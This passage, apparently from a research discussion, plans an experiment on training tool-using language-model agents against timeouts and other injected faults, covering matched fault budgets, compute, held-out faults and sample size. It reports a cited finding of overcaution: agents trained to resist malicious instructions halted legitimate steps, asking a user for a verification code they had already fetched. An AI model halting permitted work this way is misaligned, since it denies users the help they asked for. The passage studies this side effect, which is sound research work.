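The last three should use the same type of failure, such as a timeout in which the tool doesn't run. They should also have the same number of actual failures per episode, because a learned adversary may not use its whole budget. Setting a failure rate per call would not achieve this, because longer tasks would be exposed to more faults, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out. All three should treat GRPO groups the same way, or the experiment would mix the effect of timing with the effect of sharing faults.

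Equal computation is harder to arrange. The learned adversary needs its own training runs, including the fault-free runs that a success-flip reward requires. If it uses 10,000 runs, each of the other agents should get 10,000 more attempts at its tasks. Otherwise, a better result for the learned adversary might only reflect the extra computation.

Each agent should then be tested, with its policy frozen, against random timeouts, a new adversary trained against that agent, a larger adversary budget, and types of fault absent from training. Sakib's two held-out faults would suit the last test. One is a timeout that the tool reports after it has already done its work, so a retry might repeat it. The other is a result with one field missing.

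The agents also need a test with no faults, because training against bad tool results can make them too suspicious of good ones. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found in *RAISED* that agents trained to resist malicious instructions sometimes stopped before a legitimate step that a tool's output called for. In one case, the original agent fetched a verification code and finished changing a password, while the trained agent stopped and asked the user for the code. An agent trained on tool failures might similarly waste calls checking correct results.

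Three training runs per method would probably be too few. The differences between Sakib's pairs of runs had a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. With a similar spread, the standard error of the average difference would be 2.7 points for three pairs and 1.5 for ten, so a true gain of five points would be clear only with ten pairs.

If learned timing improved results only against newly trained adversaries, the agent may have become robust only to that kind of adversary. A gain over random timing on the unseen faults would be better evidence that practice with decisive failures teaches recovery in general. If the simple rule did equally well on every test, there would be no reason to train an adversary.
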